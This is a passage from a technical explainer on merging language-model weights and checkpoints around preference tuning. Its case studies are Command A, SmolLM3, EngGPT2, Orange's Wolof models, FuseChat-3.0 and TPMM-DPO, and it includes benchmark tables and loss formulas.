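Cohere had subtler problems merging expert models for Command A, its 111-billion-parameter model for businesses. According to *Command A* (2025), some experts were trained on special tokens, such as those for tool calls, that others were not. Taking those tokens' weights only from the experts trained on them worked worse than starting every expert from the same general instruction-following model. Some experts also made others perform worse after merging. Cohere identified these conflicts by leaving out one expert at a time, and traced some of them to small formatting differences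 in the data the experts shared. Adding a little data from other domains to each expert's training helped. Cohere concluded that consistency between experts mattered more than maximizing each expert's score.

### Repairing long-context ability in SmolLM3

In July 2025, Hugging Face released SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Its preference stage used APO, a family of losses that Liquid AI also drew on for LFM2. The preference pairs for answers without reasoning came from Tülu 3. For answers with reasoning, Qwen3 32B generated the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B generated the rejected ones. Olmo 3 also used this arrangement later that year.

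Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) reports gains from APO in mathematics, science, code, chat, instruction following and multilingual tasks. But the model had become worse on RULER, a benchmark of finding and using information in long inputs. Hugging Face traced the loss to earlier training on 140 billion tokens of reasoning data. The APO examples were limited to 24,000 tokens each, so they gave the model little practice with very long inputs. Merging therefore repaired a loss that had mostly occurred before preference tuning.

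To repair the model, Hugging Face first averaged several APO checkpoints, then merged the result with an earlier checkpoint that had strong long-context performance, using weights of 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. The merged model recovered the base model's RULER score on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The base model's scores, listed in Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 3B Base*, were 76.35 at 32,000 tokens, 67.85 at 64,000 and 61.03 at 128,000.

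If ability changed in proportion to the weights, mixing in a tenth of the earlier checkpoint would have restored about a tenth of the lost ability. A full recovery suggests that later training had suppressed the ability without erasing it. However, Hugging Face's written account does not include RULER scores from just before the merge or between its two steps, so it is unclear how much ability the merge restored and how much of that came from averaging the APO checkpoints.

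### EngGPT2 and the choice of strength

Engineering Group, an Italian technology company, followed this example in March 2026 by releasing a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion active per token. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla et al., 2026) describes an APO stage on about a billion tokens of pairs written by the same two Qwen3 models. The company cut the maximum length from SFT's 32,000 tokens to 16,000 because training on two answers at once takes about twice the memory.

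SmolLM3's merge used a checkpoint from before SFT, whereas EngGPT2's used the SFT model that APO had started from. The EngGPT2 team saved 16 checkpoints during APO, one every 100 steps, and merged the SFT model with two to six of them at a time. In some merges, the APO checkpoints all had the same weight, either small or large. In others, the weights rose or fell from the earliest checkpoint to the latest.

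The merges scored about the same, with a slight but consistent advantage for one that used small equal weights for the APO checkpoints. The SFT model had more than half the weight in that merge, so the result kept less than half of the average APO change. For example, four APO checkpoints at 0.1 each and the SFT model at 0.6 would keep 40% of it. The exact strength of the APO change evidently mattered little, at least on the team's benchmarks.

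| Stage | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Redux | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 50.4 | 66.8 | 47 |
| SFT | 50.7 | 73.2 | 53 |
| APO | 57.3 | 75.5 | 70 |

The APO scores are identical to the finished model's, so this row probably describes the merged model. If so, a mix made mostly of SFT weights kept a gain of 17 points on AIME, or five of the contest's 30 problems, and the table doesn't separate the effect of merging from that of APO.

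### Equal parts of base, SFT and DPO in the Wolof models

In October 2026, the French telecommunications company Orange published a clearer test, *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026). The company adapted five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to Wolof, a language with 23 million speakers, mostly in Senegal. It first ran SFT on 446,000 examples, about 90% of which contained Wolof, and then DPO on 233,804 of the public Olmo 3 Instruct pairs. None of these pairs were in Wolof and 98% were in English, because DPO was meant to restore general assistant skills.

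Finally, they averaged the original Qwen3 model, the SFT model and the DPO model in equal parts. If SFT changed the original weights $\theta_0$ by $s$ and DPO added a further change $d$, the average is

$$\frac{\theta_0 + (\theta_0 + s) + (\theta_0 + s + d)}{3} = \theta_0 + \frac{2}{3}s + \frac{1}{3}d$$

The equal mix therefore keeps two-thirds of the SFT change but only one-third of the DPO change. For comparison, Lecorvé and colleagues also made a merge without DPO, from 40% of the original model and 60% of the SFT model. The caption to their results describes every merge as a 40/60 mix, so the weights for the last row below are slightly uncertain.

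The evaluation covered 63 tasks. A score of 0 corresponds to random output, and 1 is usually the maximum.

| Stage | 14B average | 14B Wolof understanding | 14B instructions | 8B average | 8B Wolof understanding | 8B instructions | 4B average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| SFT | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
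| SFT + merging | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.54 | −1.53 |
| SFT + DPO | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| SFT + DPO + merging | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.57 | −1.52 |

This design separates the effect of merging from that of DPO, although each result comes from a single training run. For the 14B model, merging alone added 0.07 to the SFT average and DPO alone added 0.02. Applying DPO before merging gave the same average as merging alone, perhaps because the merge discarded two-thirds of the change DPO had made. For the 8B model, DPO and merging each added 0.03 on their own and 0.04 together.

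Merging with a model that knew almost no Wolof improved Wolof understanding. SFT had weakened the models' ability to follow instructions, which many Wolof tasks depend on because they require a particular format or a precise response. Recovering this general skill probably helped the models use the Wolof they had learned, which would also explain why English preference pairs helped.

Neither method repaired all the damage from SFT. The 14B model's function-calling score fell from 0.70 to 0.35 during SFT and was still 0.35 in the released model. Most of the adapted models' errors came from calling tools when none was needed. In a blind comparison by twelve Wolof speakers, the released 8B model had an Elo rating (a score based on pairwise wins) of 1,051, compared with 742 for the original Qwen3 8B and 1,112 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

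The 4B model's negative averages after DPO and merging probably exaggerate the damage. The model averaged −3.47 over 30 Wolof understanding tasks and −7.69 over 14 Wolof generation tasks. Both sums are a little below −100, which fits a score of about −110 on one task counted in both averages. That task is probably speech transcript correction, where rambling output can add any number of errors. Without it, the overall average would be about 0.2, half of the 0.40 that the model scored with DPO and no merging. Its English generation score also fell, from 0.48 to 0.11.

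The 1.7B and 0.6B models didn't collapse after the 40/60 merge without DPO, but both did after the three-way merge, so size alone doesn't explain the failure. The team had tuned its settings only on the 8B model, so other merge weights might have worked for the smaller ones. It released the 4B and 1.7B models with DPO but no merging. It released the 0.6B model after SFT alone because DPO had lowered that model's average from 0.20 to 0.17.

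### Polishing Command A after merging

Cohere merged twice before the final preference stage:

1. It trained one general instruction-following model.
2. From this model it trained six SFT experts, in code, safety, retrieval, mathematics, multilingual tasks and general long-context work, and merged them.
3. From the merged model it trained six more experts, using checkable rewards for mathematics and code and preference pairs for safety and multilingual tasks. It then merged these too.
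4. It polished the merged model with SFT, offline preference tuning and online reinforcement learning.

Merging let separate teams work in parallel, each with its own data and training method. Cohere chose the merge weights by hand and by testing small changes to the best candidate. More complex merging methods gave no significant improvement. Giving an expert model more weight usually improved performance in its own domain, but the losses in other domains were hard to predict. Evaluating a candidate on as many as 500 metrics took far more compute than creating it, which limits the appeal of adjusting DPO's strength after training.

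A merged model can combine its experts' skills but lack a consistent tone, and merging can introduce new faults. The polishing stage was meant to fix both problems. Cohere first trained the model on the best of four answers to each prompt, as ranked by a reward model. For the offline stage, it paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. It also added pairs in which the preferred answer was a correct mathematics solution or code that passed its tests, and the rejected answer was one that failed. Cohere discarded pairs in these added domains when the reward model scored the rejected answer higher.

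The offline loss was self-improving robust preference optimization (SRPO), not DPO. SRPO trains a writer $\pi$, which produces an answer $y_1$, and a reviser $\pi_\dagger$, which tries to improve it into $y_2$:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\pi_\dagger}\; \mathbb{E}\left[P(y_2 \succ y_1) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\dagger \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

$P(y_2 \succ y_1)$ is the probability that a judge prefers the revision $y_2$ to the original answer $y_1$. The reviser is trained to raise this probability, while the writer is trained to produce answers that leave little to improve. The KL terms keep both close to the reference model. SRPO did better than DPO and two other losses in Cohere's instruction-following experiments.

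The online stage is closer to DPO than its name suggests. The model writes two answers, a reward model gives them scores $R(y_1)$ and $R(y_2)$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \left[\left(R(y_1) - R(y_2)\right) - \left(\beta\,\Delta(y_1) - \beta\,\Delta(y_2)\right)\right]^2$$

The second bracket is the gap between DPO's implicit rewards. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.7, the loss is zero when the implicit rewards also differ by 0.5, whereas DPO's loss never reaches zero.

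Cohere alternated the offline and online stages until human ratings stopped improving. It found that this improved alignment with human preferences, avoided regressions and limited the model's exploitation of the reward model. Polishing had the largest effect on whether the model responded both safely and helpfully. In the earlier safety expert, offline preference tuning had mainly prevented needless refusals, while SFT was more efficient at making the model safer. Cohere's leave-one-out merges measured conflicts between experts, but did not test whether merging beats training one model on all the data.

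### Passing on abilities through pairs in FuseChat-3.0

A developer can combine a Gemma model with a Qwen model by training another model on their answers, but not by averaging their weights. *FuseChat-3.0* (Yang, Wan and colleagues, March 2025) used this approach to transfer abilities from four large models (27 to 123 billion parameters) to five smaller ones (1 to 9 billion).

For each prompt in the main chat data, every source model generated five answers, and a reward model scored them. Yang and colleagues used the highest-scoring answer overall for SFT. For DPO, they paired it with the lowest-scoring answer from the same source model. In mathematics and code, the chosen answer also had to pass a check that the rejected one failed. The final set had 64,128 pairs.

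One model wrote both answers in each pair, so its habits can't easily reveal which answer is labeled as preferred, unlike in Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs. Yang and colleagues credit this design for a 7.1-point lead over Tülu 3 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. That comparison is weak evidence, because the Llama model they started from already scored 40.5, slightly above Tülu 3's 40.2.

The stage-by-stage averages over the benchmarks are more informative.

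| Target model | Start | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.5 | 43.2 | 47.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.2 | 36.8 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.8 | 24.2 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 52.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.9 | 44.7 | 48.2 |

DPO improved every target model more than SFT did. But about three-quarters of its gain on Llama 3.1 8B came from two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. On GPQA, a science test, the score fell from 37.9 to 34.9. The preference pairs therefore transferred conversational quality much more clearly than knowledge. The results don't isolate the benefit of combining source models, since a single strong one might have produced similar gains.

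### Merging between rounds of DPO

Developers can also merge models during preference tuning. Iterative DPO builds new pairs from the model's own answers after each round, and the latest model usually becomes the next reference model. Any flaw it has learned then becomes part of the baseline, so the loss no longer penalizes that flaw as drift.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, instead average all the models so far and use the result as the next reference. They learn the merge weights from preference pairs while keeping the models frozen. An added term rewards spreading weight over several models, because otherwise nearly all of it goes to one. The final model is the one trained in the last round, not an average.

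They tested this on Llama 3.2 3B over three rounds, with 10% of the preference labels reversed. The table gives each model's win rate against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4.1 nano. All the methods use the SFT model as the reference in the first round, and the win rate after that round was 56.8%.

| Reference model | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 61.5 | 59.7 | 51.1 |
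| Simple average | 62.4 | 63.7 | 57.2 |
| Learned weights | 62.9 | 68.4 | 58.7 |

This experiment isolates merging because it changes only how the reference model is built. Simple averaging added 4 points in the third round, and learned weights added almost 5 more. Some of that extra gain may come from tuning, since Fu and Xue chose the strength of the added term using the same win rates. Without merging, rDPO, a version of the DPO loss that corrects for wrong labels, reached 65.9%, better than simple averaging.

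Fu and Xue attribute the benefit to less accumulated label noise. That can't be the whole explanation, because learned merging raised the third-round win rate from 63.9% to 70.8% even when they reversed no labels. Merging in earlier models probably keeps the result nearer to the SFT model, so it may help by limiting total drift. Keeping the SFT model as the reference in every round would test this explanation. Merging also can't make up for very bad data. With half the labels reversed, the final model won 50.1% of comparisons, no better than the SFT model.
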